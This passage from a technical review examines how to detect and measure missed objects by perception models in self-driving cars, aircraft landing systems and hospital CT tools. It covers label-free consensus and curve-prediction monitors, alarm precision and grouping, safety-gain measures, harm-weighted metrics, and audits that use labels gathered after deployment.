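The agreement score rises with p, the probability that the detector finds the object, when p is above 0.5. Below 0.5, the score rises as the detector gets worse. A detector that finds the object 10% of the time would score 0.82, the same as one that finds it 90% of the time, because misses in both versions also count as agreement. Manoharan and colleagues avoid this by scoring a pair of versions 0 if neither contains a box. With perfectly placed boxes, the two detectors would then score 0.01 and 0.81.

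The correction works only if the detector has found nothing. Suppose an image shows two pedestrians. The old detector finds both in every version of the image, with average overlaps of 0.95 and 0.75, and scores 0.85. The new detector scores higher, at 0.95, because it consistently misses the harder pedestrian and only its overlap of 0.95 on the first is counted.

Manoharan and colleagues compared the consensus score with F1 on 1,000 KITTI images. For a Faster R-CNN and a RetinaNet, the two measures ranked the same detector higher in 95% of cases, while mean confidence agreed with F1 in only 55%. But the 95% figure covers only 130 images. The other 870 were excluded because the two detectors had nearly the same F1 or because their consensus scores were too close. For three other pairs of detectors, agreement was 91%, 89% and 73%. The lowest figure came from comparing a barely trained detector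 with a fully trained one, which should have been an easy case.

After release, developers could not set aside the images with nearly equal F1, because computing F1 requires labels. Based on the proportions that Manoharan and colleagues report, the score would rank one detector clearly above the other on roughly 290 of the 1,000 images, but the detectors have nearly equal F1 on about 160 of these. The score is therefore better suited to choosing images for a person to review than to deciding whether to install an update. Computing it also takes nine runs of the detector, or about a quarter of a second per image on a fast graphics card, which is acceptable for recorded images but slow for a moving car.

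### Where missed objects disappear

Like the consensus score, box stability and PCR have difficulty with missed objects because they start from boxes that the detector has reported. If dropout makes a box vanish, box stability leaves it out of the average, because it makes only as many pairs as there are boxes in the run with fewer boxes. Yang and colleagues acknowledge that the method may fail when the mAP is as low as 1 or 2 points, since too many objects then have no box to compare.

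PCR uses more of the detector's output, but only the candidates that overlap a final box. A missed pedestrian with a low-scoring final box therefore affects the estimate, but one with no final box nearby does not, even if the detector produced a candidate there.

The estimates can still respond to misses indirectly. Misses lower the true mAP of each distorted set, so the fitted line reflects how many objects a detector usually misses when its remaining boxes become unsteady. Inferring misses from unsteady boxes is reasonable for a dirty lens, because blur affects every object in the image. It works poorly when the detector misses people in dark coats on a well-lit street, because the boxes on the cars remain as steady as before.

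Even a perfect estimate of mAP would not reveal the number of misses, because mAP also depends on how accurately the detector places its boxes. Standard mAP averages over ten IoU thresholds, from 0.50 to 0.95. Suppose a detector finds 60% of the cars, makes no false detections, and places its boxes well enough to meet five of the ten thresholds. Its mAP is 60 × 5/10, or 30. If it starts to miss ten more cars in every hundred, its mAP falls to 50 × 5/10, or 25. If it instead finds as many cars as before but its boxes become looser and meet only four thresholds, its mAP falls to 60 × 4/10, or 24. The looser boxes would therefore produce a slightly stronger warning than the extra misses.

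### DOBI: recall and false detections at every threshold

*Detector Operating Behavior Inference via Data-Space Sampling* (Becker, Weiss and Hübner, November 2026) describes DOBI, a method that estimates recall directly. DOBI uses the activations for one unlabelled image to predict the detector's recall, precision and number of false boxes per image at every confidence threshold.

1. Becker and colleagues apply 17 kinds of distortion, each at three strengths, to COCO photographs of people. With the unaltered photographs, this gives 18 conditions.
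2. They run a small detector, YOLOv10-Nano, on all the images. For each condition, they use the labels to measure recall, precision and false boxes at every threshold.
3. They reduce the detector's feature maps for each image to the mean and maximum of every channel.
4. They train a small network to predict from these numbers the curves for the image's condition.
5. The network outputs values at 16 thresholds, and a smooth curve connects them. Its design ensures that recall and false boxes can only fall as the threshold rises.

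Every image in a condition has the same target recall, so the prediction applies to images of that kind in general and does not indicate whether the detector has missed someone in a particular image. But the target recall comes from labels, so it counts people who have no candidate box, whom the box-based scores leave out.

Becker and colleagues tested DOBI on 85,800 distorted and unaltered versions of 1,650 new photographs. Their baseline predicted the same curve for every image, the average over all conditions. For the curve of precision against recall, the average error was 0.128 with the baseline and 0.054 with DOBI. For the curve of recall against false boxes, it was 0.129 with the baseline and 0.034 with DOBI. Averaging the predictions from 32 images of the same condition reduced the error in precision only to 0.044, so here too most of the error is systematic.

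They also used the predicted curves to choose the threshold with the highest predicted F1 for each image. In the table, F1 is averaged over the 18 conditions, while the other figures are calculated from all images pooled together.

| Threshold | F1 | Recall | Precision | False boxes per image |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed, best for unaltered images | 0.6407 | 51.2% | 88.8% | 0.15 |
| Fixed, best for the average curve | 0.6536 | 55.6% | 81.7% | 0.29 |
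| DOBI | 0.6604 | 56.6% | 79.9% | 0.33 |
| Chosen with the condition known | 0.6604 | 56.7% | 79.1% | 0.34 |
| Best for each condition, using test labels | 0.6620 | 56.5% | 80.0% | 0.32 |

DOBI did as well as a rule that was given the type of distortion, and came close to the best possible result. However, about two thirds of its gain over the first threshold came from simply using a lower threshold, which requires no monitor. Compared with that lower threshold, DOBI found one more person in every hundred. Even the best thresholds left more than 40% of the people undetected, so adjusting the threshold can recover only a small part of the misses.

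A system could use the same curves to find as many people as possible while staying within a limit on false boxes. With a limit of 0.1 false boxes per image, DOBI's raw predictions led to too many in about ten of the 18 conditions. After Becker and colleagues added a safety margin based on labelled validation images, DOBI stayed within the limit in all 18, with a recall of 46.2%. A fixed threshold that also met the limit in every condition had a recall of 43.8%.

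### When a lookup does better

A simpler method often predicts better than DOBI's network of continuous curves. It trains a classifier to recognise the condition and returns the curves stored for that condition, or a mixture if several conditions are plausible. The table gives the average curve error of this lookup and of two versions of DOBI, which predict values at 16 and 32 thresholds.

| Test conditions | DOBI, 16 | DOBI, 32 | Lookup |
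|---|---|---|---|
| The 18 training conditions | 0.044 | 0.036 | 0.026 |
| Known distortions at two new strengths | 0.060 | 0.056 | 0.055 |
| Strengths between many stored ones | 0.051 | 0.045 | 0.038 |
| Pairs of distortions never combined in training | 0.091 | 0.081 | 0.087 |

The lookup recognised the right condition in only 76% of the images in the first row, but it mostly confused conditions with similar curves, so these mistakes had little effect. Becker and colleagues had predicted that the 32-threshold version would perform better in the second row, but they report that the test refuted this. When two distortions occurred together in a new combination, that version was better on average because it made fewer large errors, although it was better in only 49% of the combinations. This advantage could matter because real driving often combines conditions, such as darkness, rain and a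 dirty lens.

Performance is harder to predict under a type of distortion that was absent from training. Becker and colleagues retrained DOBI without one type at a time and then tested it on that type. When the omitted type was noise or fog, DOBI still predicted the precision-recall curve much better than the average curve did. But for glass blur, which resembles a view through frosted glass, its error was 0.161, compared with 0.099 for the average curve, and its output would not have shown an operator that its prediction was the worse of the two.

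Becker and colleagues then replaced the distortions with real conditions from BDD100K. They divided the images into city streets, highways and residential areas, by day and by night, and trained new monitors on them. For comparison, they trained a monitor that receives only measurements of the image's brightness.

| Curve error | Vehicles | People |
|---|---|---|
| Average curve | 0.068 | 0.059 |
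| Brightness only | 0.037 | 0.041 |
| DOBI | 0.031 | 0.036 |
| Lookup | 0.024 | 0.030 |

DOBI performed better than both the average curve and brightness, but brightness alone accounts for most of the improvement over the average curve. Choosing thresholds with DOBI raised F1 by only 0.005 for vehicles and 0.006 for people.

The real images also show that artificial weather can be a poor substitute for real weather. In the distorted photographs, simulated snow lowered the detector's F1 for people from 0.86 to 0.66 at the fixed threshold. In BDD100K, the curves for vehicles on rainy, snowy or overcast days differed from those on clear days by little more than two samples of the same condition differ from each other, while the curves at night differed much more. The two results cover different objects and images, and "snowy" may only mean snow on the ground, but a monitor trained on the simulated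 snow could easily have given wrong estimates of the detector's performance on a real winter day.

DOBI's results for people were also worst at night. City streets were the only night-time setting with enough people for a reliable test. DOBI's error there was 0.037, while the average curve, which happened to resemble the true one, had an error of only 0.021. For 46% of these images, DOBI's prediction was closest to the curve for daytime highways.

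## How alarms are tested and what the tests leave out

Researchers test an alarm on labelled frames by counting how often it sounds when the detector has missed an object and when it hasn't. These counts depend on how the researchers define a miss, divide the data and set the alarm's threshold, so an alarm can do well in a test and still be of little use in a car.

### A validation procedure

A sound test has six steps.

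1. Define which misses matter. Ferreira, Guérin and colleagues (2024), in *Safety Monitoring of Machine Learning Perception Functions*, a survey of the field, contrast a missed pedestrian who is crossing the road with a tree that the software takes for a street lamp, which might not change the car's behaviour at all. The definition should fix the types of object, the area around the car and how badly placed a box may be.
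2. Split the data by scene. nuScenes has labels for two frames a second, so a random split of its frames would put nearly identical scans into the training and test sets.
3. Choose the alarm's threshold on data outside both the training set and the test set, and then keep it.
4. Report the alarm's recall together with its false-alarm rate, since an alarm that always sounds has a recall of 100%.
5. Test in conditions that are absent from the training data of both the detector and the alarm.
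6. Measure the effect on the whole system, for example by running the same simulated drives with and without the alarm.

Ferreira and colleagues name the lack of a standard evaluation among the field's biggest limitations, though they do not count how many studies skip each step. They report that most studies of changed conditions add artificial damage to test images. They also cite work by Haq and colleagues in which simulated drives revealed safety violations that tests of the model alone had not.

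A monitor's test results depend on how its threshold is chosen. Yatbaz and colleagues report false-alarm rates at fixed recalls for TRIM, their monitor for road users that a laser-scan detector misses. They chose thresholds that reach those recalls on the test frames themselves, but a developer has to fix the threshold in advance. With the threshold fixed at 0.5, the best monitor's recall averaged 66% over three training runs, with a standard deviation of 10 percentage points, although its AUROC barely varied.

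### How often an alarm is right

Let p be the share of frames with a miss, r the alarm's recall and f its false-alarm rate. Among N frames there are N × p × r correct alarms and N × (1 − p) × f false ones, so

precision = p × r / (p × r + (1 − p) × f)

In TRIM's test, p was 15.25%. At 95% recall, the best monitor's false-alarm rate was 75.9%, which gives

0.1525 × 0.95 / (0.1525 × 0.95 + 0.8475 × 0.759) = 18%

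The table gives the same calculation at 50% recall and for a road where only 1% of frames contain a miss. The counts are based on two frames a second.

| Frames with a miss | Recall | False-alarm rate | Correct alarms per minute | False alarms per minute | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 15.25% | 95% | 75.9% | 17 | 77 | 18% |
| 15.25% | 50% | 23.9% | 9 | 24 | 27% |
| 1% | 95% | 75.9% | 1.1 | 90 | 1.2% |
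| 1% | 50% | 23.9% | 0.6 | 28 | 2.1% |

The last two rows hold recall and the false-alarm rate constant as misses become rarer. These rates might get worse, because a better detector's misses are probably harder to recognise.

Dividing correct alarms by false ones shows what a useful alarm would need:

correct alarms / false alarms = p/(1 − p) × r/f

If 1% of frames contain a miss, recall must be 99 times the false-alarm rate for half of the alarms to be right. At 50% recall, that means a false-alarm rate of 0.5%, and TRIM's rate at that recall is 47 times as high.

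### Grouping alarms over time

These counts include each frame's alarm separately, but a driver would hear alarms in six consecutive frames as one warning. Suppose a system divides the drive into three-second stretches of six frames and gives at most one warning per stretch, and that 15.25% of the stretches have a miss in every frame while the rest have none. The table shows the results for TRIM's threshold for 50% recall. The first three rows assume that the alarm's errors are independent from frame to frame, and the last assumes that its output is the same in all six frames.

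| When the system warns | Misses flagged | Clear stretches flagged | False warnings per minute | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| At least one alarm in six frames | 98% | 81% | 13.7 | 18% |
| At least three alarms | 66% | 15% | 2.6 | 44% |
| At least four alarms | 34% | 3% | 0.5 | 66% |
| Any of these rules, identical answers | 50% | 24% | 4.1 | 27% |

In the last row, grouping cuts false alarms from 24 a minute to about 4, but the alarm is no better at recognising misses and its precision is unchanged. A drop in warnings therefore doesn't show that the alarm has improved.

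Waiting for three alarms would help a great deal if the errors were independent, but the real benefit is probably closer to the last row. Groß and colleagues found that voting over successive images of a sign removed far fewer errors than independence would imply, and TRIM's four-frame windows overlap, so consecutive scores share most of their input. At two frames a second, waiting for the third alarm also adds at least one second. Yatbaz and colleagues have not tested grouped alarms, and they list predicting when a miss begins as future work.

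### Safety gained, hazard remaining and availability lost

Guerin, Ferreira and colleagues (2022), in *Unifying Evaluation of Machine Learning Safety Monitors*, propose three measures that can describe either single frames or a whole system. They compare the system as it is, the system with a monitor, and an ideal system whose detector makes no errors. Each gets a safety score S and a mission score M, which reflects how much of its task it completes. Averaged over the test,

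safety gain = S(with monitor) − S(without monitor)

residual hazard = S(ideal detector) − S(with monitor)

availability cost = M(without monitor) − M(with monitor)

The safety gain and the residual hazard add up to the hazard that the detector causes on its own.

In the simplest version, the detector is either right or wrong about each frame. The safety gain is p × r, the residual hazard is p × (1 − r), and the availability cost is (1 − p) × f. TRIM at 95% recall would have a safety gain of 0.145, a residual hazard of 0.008 and an availability cost of 0.643. *Explaining Unreliable Perception in Automated Driving* also compares monitors by these three measures.

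Scores are most informative when they describe what happens to the vehicle. Guerin and colleagues simulated a car that brakes when its detector, YOLOv5, reports a pedestrian in the danger zone. A pedestrian steps out from between parked cars, and a monitor stops the car if the image has too little contrast or if detection boxes appear implausibly from one frame to the next. They ran the scene 53 times with different kinds of image damage, such as smoke, sun flare and noise, and scored the runs in two ways.

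| What the scores describe | Safety gain | Residual hazard | Availability cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frames with a detection error | 0.187 | 0.060 | 0.065 |
| Accidents and time spent driving | 0.075 | 0.075 | 0.800 |

The monitor looks better when scored by frame, with 76% recall and a false-alarm rate of 9%, than when scored by run. Without it, about eight of the 53 runs ended in an accident. It prevented only half of these, though eight accidents are too few to measure the safety gain precisely, and it reduced availability by 80%. Availability probably fell so much mainly because an alarm stops the car for the rest of the run. If false alarms were independent, a rate of 9% would produce the first one after about 12 of a run's 220 frames. A car that could drive on after a false alarm would lose less time.

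A false alarm can also reduce safety. In another experiment, Guerin and colleagues tested a monitor that rejects emergency landing zones for a drone. The monitor removed 80% of the hazard when they scored each zone separately, but 34% when they scored where the drone landed. The second figure was lower because rejecting a safe zone sometimes forced the drone to open its parachute where it was.

### Three monitors for an aircraft landing

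In *Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning* (April 2026), Dario, Chenevier and colleagues applied the three measures to a detector that finds the runway in images from an approaching aircraft. They trained a small YOLOv5 on 6,410 synthetic images of 22 runways and validated it on 1,458 images of five others. They kept each runway in one set because images of the same runway are too similar to split between sets. The test set had 2,212 synthetic images of 79 other runways, with one runway per image.

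An image counted as wrong if the detector missed the runway or reported a false one, so the figures cover both kinds of error. A predicted box needed an IoU of at least 0.7 with the true box to count as a match. By these rules, the detector was wrong on 20.2% of the images. Its recall of 78.1% implies that it was wrong on at least 21.9%, so the two published figures are slightly inconsistent.

The researchers combined three kinds of monitor.

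- The position monitor checks whether the aircraft's position and angles lie within the range for a normal approach, for example at most three nautical miles from the runway.
- The image monitor measures brightness, saturation, the variety of pixel values and the amount of edges. It rejects an image if any of these is extreme compared with the training images.
- The activation monitor checks whether values from the detector's last layer fall within the ranges recorded for correct detections, much like the box-shaped range checks used for novelty detection.

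| Monitor | Safety gain | Residual hazard | Availability cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0.202 | 0 |
| Position | 0.046 | 0.156 | 0.159 |
| Image | 0.041 | 0.161 | 0.150 |
| Activation | 0.040 | 0.162 | 0.066 |
| Position and activation | 0.074 | 0.127 | 0.203 |
| All three | 0.097 | 0.105 | 0.311 |

Together, the monitors tested by Dario and colleagues reject 41% of the images and catch 48% of the errors, while rejecting 41% at random would catch 41%. The activation monitor is clearly better than chance, since 38% of the images it rejects contain errors, compared with 20% of the whole test set. The position and image monitors are barely better than chance, at 22% and 21%. The researchers conclude that the monitors complement one another because their combined gain nearly equals the sum of the separate gains, but monitors that reject different images at random would also have gains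 that nearly add up.

The researchers then damaged the test images in five ways, at three strengths each. The next table, calculated from their results, shows how often each monitor rejected images that the detector handled incorrectly and images that it handled correctly.

| Damage | Images the detector gets wrong | Image monitor: wrong / right images rejected | Activation monitor: wrong / right images rejected |
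|---|---|---|---|
| None | 20% | 20% / 19% | 20% / 8% |
| Mild fog | 24% | 37% / 41% | 21% / 10% |
| Strong fog | 29% | 96% / 94% | 27% / 13% |
| Medium frosted-glass blur | 39% | 16% / 22% | 16% / 18% |
| Mild noise | 32% | 100% / 100% | 12% / 17% |
| Strong noise | 82% | 100% / 100% | 6% / 46% |

The image monitor responds strongly to fog and noise, but within each condition it rejects images the detector got right about as often as those it got wrong. In strong fog, the detector was right on 71% of the images, but the monitor rejected nearly all of them. Dario and colleagues consider this acceptable because such conditions are rare. Medium blur is worse because the detector's errors nearly doubled while the monitor hardly reacted.

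The activation monitor failed in strong noise, where it rejected almost half of the images the detector got right but only 6% of those it got wrong. Its values come from the boxes the detector reports, so it probably had nothing to check in many of the images where the detector missed the runway.

Dario and colleagues conclude that availability with these monitors is still too low for safety-critical use. They score each image separately, but an aircraft records many images during one approach, so the availability cost of 0.311 does not mean that pilots would have to break off 31% of landings.

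### Weighting misses by harm

Counting every miss equally favours a detector that finds many distant parked cars over one that finds the single car about to hit the vehicle. Ceccarelli and Montecchi (2023), in *Evaluating Object (Mis)Detection From a Safety and Reliability Perspective*, give each object a criticality between 0 and 1, based on three numbers: its distance now, how close it will come if it and the vehicle keep their present velocities, and how soon it will do so. Each number x becomes a score by comparison with a limit Z, beyond which the score is 0:

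score = max(0, 1 − x²/Z²)

The three scores combine into

criticality = 1 − (1 − distance score) × (1 − approach score) × (1 − time score)

Suppose the limits are 30 metres, 20 metres and 8 seconds. A car 12 metres away that will pass within 4 metres in 4 seconds has scores of 0.84, 0.96 and 0.75, and a criticality of 0.998. A car 27 metres away that is driving away has a criticality of 0.19, because only its distance counts. Suppose a scene contains the first car and two like the second. A detector that finds only the two departing cars has an ordinary recall of 67% but finds 28% of the total criticality, while one that finds only the approaching car has a recall of 33% and finds 72%.

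Ceccarelli and Montecchi also weight false boxes, because a falsely detected car directly ahead may cause needless braking. They combined both weightings into a version of average precision and used it to rank nine car detectors on nuScenes under 1,500 combinations of the three limits. When a box had to lie within 0.5 metres of the real car, the ranking differed from the ordinary one in 567 combinations, though only two or four positions changed each time. When a box could lie up to 4 metres away, the ranking differed in 1,425 combinations, and in some of these the detector with the best ordinary score lost first place. Developers should therefore set the limits from the vehicle's speed and surroundings before they compare detectors, so that they can't choose limits that favour a particular one.

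Planning-based metrics avoid hand-written weights. PKL (planning KL-divergence) runs a planner once with the labelled objects and once with the detector's boxes, then measures how much the vehicle's predicted positions differ. A score of 0 means the detection errors did not change the plan.

*Validation of Safety Metrics for Object Detectors in Autonomous Driving* (Rønnestad, Ceccarelli and Montecchi, 2024) compares PKL with the criticality scores. In one scene, where the vehicle turns right at a junction, a detector that reported two nonexistent cars just ahead had a worse criticality score than another detector (0.69 against 0.96, where 1 is best) but a better PKL (0.7 against 3.7). Deleting the other detector's correct box for the nearest car improved its PKL to 3.3, even though missing that car would be dangerous. Over 894 scenes, the correlation between the two kinds of score was only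 0.21, or 0.32 by rank. It rose to about 0.6 when the researchers deleted correct boxes near the vehicle and looked only at scenes with at most four cars. PKL reacted more strongly to false boxes and the criticality score to misses, which is a good reason to report both.

These metrics need labels, so a car cannot compute them while driving. *Online Collision Risk Estimation via Monocular Depth-Aware Object Detectors and Fuzzy Inference* (Liao, Xu and colleagues, 2024) describes an alarm that estimates collision risk without labels. A second network estimates the distance of every pixel in the camera image. Simple image processing then outlines nearby objects, and the monitor compares these outlines with the detector's boxes. A set of rules turns the disagreement in position and distance into a risk score between 0 and 1. The score stayed low in one example where the detector missed several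 distant objects, and rose in another where it missed nearby pedestrians.

| Condition | Objects the detector missed | Share the depth method found |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary traffic | 1,279 | 30% |
| Artificial noise | 1,381 | 47% |
| Simulated rain | 922 | 41% |
| Simulated snow | 1,211 | 35% |
| Night | 495 | 30% |

In simulated parking manoeuvres, the car slowed down whenever the score passed 0.5, and it avoided more than 80% of collisions. Liao and colleagues do not report how often it slowed down unnecessarily, so the effect of false alarms on the car's availability is unknown.

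Weighting by harm can also filter out harmless alarms from an existing monitor. *Task-Aware Risk Estimation of Perception Failures for Autonomous Vehicles* (2023) takes a failure that a monitor has detected, constructs a plausible alternative scene, and calculates how much riskier the car's plan would be there. On NuPlan, a driving dataset for planners, its F1 score for deciding when the car needs a safety manoeuvre was twice that of the best baseline. Such a filter cannot warn about misses that the monitor did not detect.

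### Errors and habits that benchmarks ignore

Labels that omit objects distort an alarm's test results as well as a detector's. Suppose an alarm flags 100 frames, and the labels show that the detector missed an object in 50 of them. If the detector and the labellers both missed an object in 25 of the other 50, the alarm's true precision is 75%, not 50%. This matters more for better alarms, because a larger share of their apparent false alarms may be correct. Incomplete labels also affect training. If labellers and the detector both tend to overlook small, half-hidden pedestrians, the training data mark those frames as free of misses, and the alarm learns not to flag them. Penquitt and colleagues found large gaps in the labels of standard datasets, but none of the alarm experiments described so far measured how such gaps affected their results.

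Like the traffic-sign alarm, TRIM was probably trained on scenes the detector had also been trained on, where misses tend to be fewer and less typical. Misses occurred in 13.5% of frames in the scenes used to train the monitor, 16.4% in those used to tune it and 15.3% in the test scenes. Differences between scenes are large enough to hide a modest effect of training both on the same scenes, and similar shares do not prove that the misses were of the same kind.

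Consecutive frames also make a test look larger than it is. TRIM's test has 918 frames with a miss. If these were independent, a measured recall of 50% would have a margin of error of about 3 percentage points at 95% confidence. But they come from at most 150 scenes, and the detector can miss the same hidden cyclist in many of them. If the 918 frames covered 100 separate misses, and the alarm fired on either every frame of a miss or none, the margin would be about 10 points. Researchers can estimate the real margin by repeatedly drawing a random set of whole scenes, with repeats allowed, and measuring how much the recall varies between draws.

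The benchmarks also leave out the people who have to respond. Alarm fatigue can make an alarm with high recall less useful than one with low recall. Suppose a remote operator responds to 20% of the warnings from an alarm that is nearly always wrong, and to 90% of the warnings from one that is usually right. If the first alarm flags 95% of misses and the second flags 50%, the operator responds to 19% of misses with the first and 45% with the second. These response rates are invented, and real ones would depend on the task, the operator's training and how long the shift has lasted. To measure them, researchers would have to put people in a simulator for hours, with misses as rare as on real roads, and record how their responses change. An automatic response avoids fatigue, but Ferreira and colleagues point out that emergency braking can be dangerous on a motorway.

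## Audits after release: measuring misses with labels gathered later

The labels needed to measure misses can be gathered after the detector runs. If a car stores a random sample of its images, people can label them days later and count the objects the detector missed. This is the most direct way to learn the miss rate after deployment, because it requires no assumption about how the new images differ from earlier ones.

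The sample of images has to be random. If the car saves only images in which the detector reported something or the driver braked, the audit leaves out many of the misses it should count.

### How many objects to label

Suppose auditors label n objects and find that the detector's recall is r. The margin of error d, at 95% confidence, is about

d = 1.96 × √(r(1 − r)/n), so n = 1.96² × r(1 − r)/d²

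To estimate a recall near 95% to within one percentage point, with 95% confidence, auditors need about 1,825 objects (3.84 × 0.0475 / 0.0001). Halving the margin takes four times as many. Only real objects of the class being audited count, so if one frame in 50 shows a cyclist, auditors must go through about 91,000 random frames to find 1,825 cyclists.

If an audit finds no misses among n objects, the miss rate is at most about 3/n with 95% confidence, or 1% for 300 objects. This limit comes from the chance of finding no misses, which is (1 − m)ⁿ if the true miss rate is m, and which falls to 5% when m is about 3/n. If the audit finds one miss, the limit rises to about 4.7/n, so showing a miss rate below 0.1% takes about 4,700 objects instead of 3,000.

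Both formulas assume that misses are independent, but a detector that misses one pedestrian in a dark street is more likely to miss the next one too. If each scene contributes k objects and misses within a scene have a correlation of ρ, the required number grows by a factor of

1 + (k − 1) × ρ

With ten pedestrians per scene and a correlation of 0.2, an audit needs 2.8 times as many pedestrians, about 5,100 instead of 1,825. Labelling one pedestrian in each of 1,825 separate scenes would give the same precision. The audit can also show whether a conformal threshold still keeps misses below its limit.

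### Why flagged frames are not enough

Labelling only the frames that an alarm flags makes an audit less expensive, but it leaves out the misses in other frames. Suppose a fleet records 10,000 frames in a night and its alarm flags 500 of them. If 40% of the flagged frames and 1% of the rest contain a miss, there are 200 frames with a miss among the flagged ones and 95 among the other 9,500. An audit of flagged frames alone would leave out those 95, which are 32% of all frames with a miss. It also couldn't measure the alarm's recall, because that depends on how many misses the alarm failed to flag.

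The bias can also distort comparisons over time. Suppose developers retrain the detector on the flagged frames, and the next night the misses in flagged frames fall from 200 to 100 while those in unflagged frames stay at 95. An audit of only the flagged frames would show a drop of half, but total misses would have fallen from 295 to 195, or by about a third.

The remedy is to sample from both groups and weight the results. In this example, auditors label 1,000 frames.

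| | Flagged frames | Other frames |
|---|---|---|
| Frames recorded | 500 | 9,500 |
| Frames labelled | 200 | 800 |
| Labelled frames with a miss | 80 | 8 |
| Recorded frames per labelled frame | 2.5 | 11.9 |
| Estimated frames with a miss | 200 | 95 |

The estimated share of frames with a miss is 0.05 × 40% + 0.95 × 1%, or 2.95%. Without the weights, the 88 frames with misses among the 1,000 audited would have given an estimate of 8.8%, about three times as high.

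Splitting the sample this way also makes the estimate more precise. The margin of error is 0.74 percentage points, and a simple random sample would need about 2,000 frames to match it. Even a mediocre alarm can therefore be useful to auditors, because it shows where misses are concentrated and the weights correct for its mistakes.

The estimate for the unflagged frames is imprecise because it depends on only eight misses. At 95% confidence, the true number of unflagged frames with a miss could be from about 40 to 190, which puts the alarm's recall between 51% and 83%. If the auditors had found no misses in those 800 frames, up to about 36 of the 9,500 could still have contained one.

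### People and larger models as labellers

Human labels are the usual standard, but people also overlook objects. Penquitt and colleagues reviewed samples of 500 or 600 images from four datasets whose labels experts had already corrected, and found unlabeled objects in three of them. *From Label Error Detection to Correction* (2025), a study of errors in detection datasets, put the share of objects without a proper original label at 18% or 49%, depending on whether small objects and regions excluded from scoring were counted.

 

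Larger models are a cheaper source of labels. A model that is too slow for a car can run overnight on stored images. *Auto-Labeling Data for Object Detection* (Griffin, Gangwar and colleagues, 2025) used large vision-language models, which process both images and text, to label images without human help. Small detectors trained on these labels stayed competitive on several datasets, at a much lower labelling cost. But training can tolerate some missing examples, so labels that are good enough for training may still lack the objects that matter in an audit.

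Ordinary detectors miss many of the overlooked objects they are used to find. In *From Label Error Detection to Correction*, the corrected labels contained 330 objects that the original labels had omitted or boxed badly. The detector YOLOX levelled off after finding 186 of these (56%), and Cascade R-CNN after finding 260 (79%). Most of the detection-based methods found 150 to 200 of them at no more than the cost of the cheapest form of human labelling.

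Vision-language models can make the opposite mistake and report something that isn't there. *MissingBench-Verified* (2026) tested nine of them on photographs edited to remove an essential part of an object, and the models often reported the part as visible. An audit that relied on such a model would count misses that never happened. The experiment also tested whether a made-up detector report that the part was absent changed the models' answers. Auditors who want independent answers should withhold the detector's output from the model. Cost is a small obstacle, since running all nine models once over the images cost about $18.

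These three experiments do not measure how many of a deployed detector's misses a large model finds, which is what an auditor most needs to know. Suppose a detector finds 900 of 1,000 objects. A larger model finds 891 of those 900 and 60 of the 100 that the detector missed. If auditors treat these 951 objects as the truth, the detector's recall appears to be 891/951, or 94%, instead of 90%. If the larger model also reports 50 objects that don't exist and that the detector did not report, the apparent recall drops to 89%, which is close to the true value only because the two kinds of error happen to nearly cancel.

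False positive labels distort measured recall most when the condition being detected is rare. Chavoshi, Trivedi and colleagues (2025), in *Impact of Label Noise from Large Language Models Generated Annotations*, simulated 10,000 medical cases, 10% of them with a disease, and a detector that made no errors. When the labeller marked 10% of the healthy cases as diseased, it added 900 false cases to the 1,000 real ones, and the detector's recall appeared to be 53%. The paper's abstract gives the same 53% for a labeller that wrongly marks 5% of healthy cases, but the arithmetic gives 69%. If only 1% of cases had the disease, wrongly marking 1% of the healthy ones would halve the apparent recall.

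In Chavoshi and colleagues' random trials, the labeller and the detector erred independently. Real labellers and detectors tend to struggle with the same faint or half-hidden objects, which biases the estimate in the opposite direction. People can remove most of the false labels by checking every object that the larger model reports and the detector doesn't. To find objects that both miss, they also have to label a random sample of the frames on which the two agree.

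### Drivers and second passes

When a driver brakes or takes the wheel, the intervention marks a moment worth labelling without any extra work. But the driver may have intervened because of a bad plan or unease, so someone still has to look at the images to check for a miss. Interventions also leave out misses that the driver didn't notice or that made no difference to the drive, so they are useful for finding serious misses but poorly suited to calculating a miss rate.

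Repeated passes over the same road can supply labels for stationary objects, provided the detector finds them on some of the passes. If ten cars pass a stop sign and seven detect it, the other three probably missed it. Later frames from a single drive can also supply labels, because a sign that is a few pixels wide at 200 metres is easy to label at 20 metres.

### Hospitals, where a late label already exists

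Labels are easier to gather in hospitals than for fleets of cars, because a radiologist normally examines every scan anyway and writes a report. Many hospitals use commercial tools that flag CT scans with signs of intracranial haemorrhage (bleeding inside the skull) so that radiologists can read those scans first. The tools usually classify the scan as a whole, so a miss is a scan with a bleed that the tool did not flag.

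*Retrospective comparison of three commercial artificial intelligence algorithms* (Järlevi, Lindbom and colleagues, 2026) tested three such tools on 3,902 head scans from consecutive emergency patients at a Stockholm hospital. The hospital was not using any of the tools, so they could not have influenced the radiologists. Two radiologists had read each scan, the first usually a trainee. If either radiologist or any tool suspected a bleed, an expert reviewed the images, which confirmed 176 bleeds in total.

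| | Bleeds missed | Miss rate | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tool A | 68 | 38.6% | 105 |
| Tool B | 64 | 36.4% | 94 |
| Aidoc | 17 | 9.7% | 39 |
| First radiologist | 24 | 13.6% | 21 |
| Second radiologist | 8 | 4.5% | 17 |

All three tools had regulatory clearance in the US and Europe, but two missed more than a third of the bleeds. The makers of those two asked to remain anonymous.

Even with almost 4,000 scans, the measurement is imprecise because bleeds are rare. Aidoc's true miss rate could be from 5.7% to 15%. Measuring a recall near 90% to within one percentage point would take about 3,500 bleeds, or about 77,000 scans at this hospital's rate.

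Järlevi and colleagues also counted 3,517 scans as free of bleeds without further review because both radiologists and all three tools had considered them clear. Any bleed that all five missed therefore doesn't appear in the table. If an expert reviewed 300 randomly chosen scans from this group and found no bleeds, there could still be about 35 among the 3,517.

The second radiologist's reports would have been a good but imperfect substitute for the expert review. The radiologist missed eight bleeds, of which Aidoc found six, and reported 17 that weren't there. Aidoc's true recall was 90%, but measured against those reports it would have been between 83% and 92%, depending on how many of the 17 it also flagged.

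Reports used to check a tool can miss more findings than the tool does. *AI-assisted hemorrhage detection following endovascular stroke treatment* covers 495 scans taken after stroke treatment, of which 197 showed bleeding. The tool missed 4.1% of those 197 and the routine reports missed 8.1%, although the tool raised more false alarms. An auditor who trusted the reports would have counted some of the tool's correct detections as false alarms.

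### Language models that read the reports

Reports are free text, so labels have to be extracted from them. In *A Multi-agent Large Language Model Framework to Automatically Assess Performance*, Flanders, Peng and colleagues (2025) used nine language models to label 29,766 head scans from 14 hospitals, based on the conclusions of the scans' reports. They compared these labels with the output of a commercial tool from Viz.ai.

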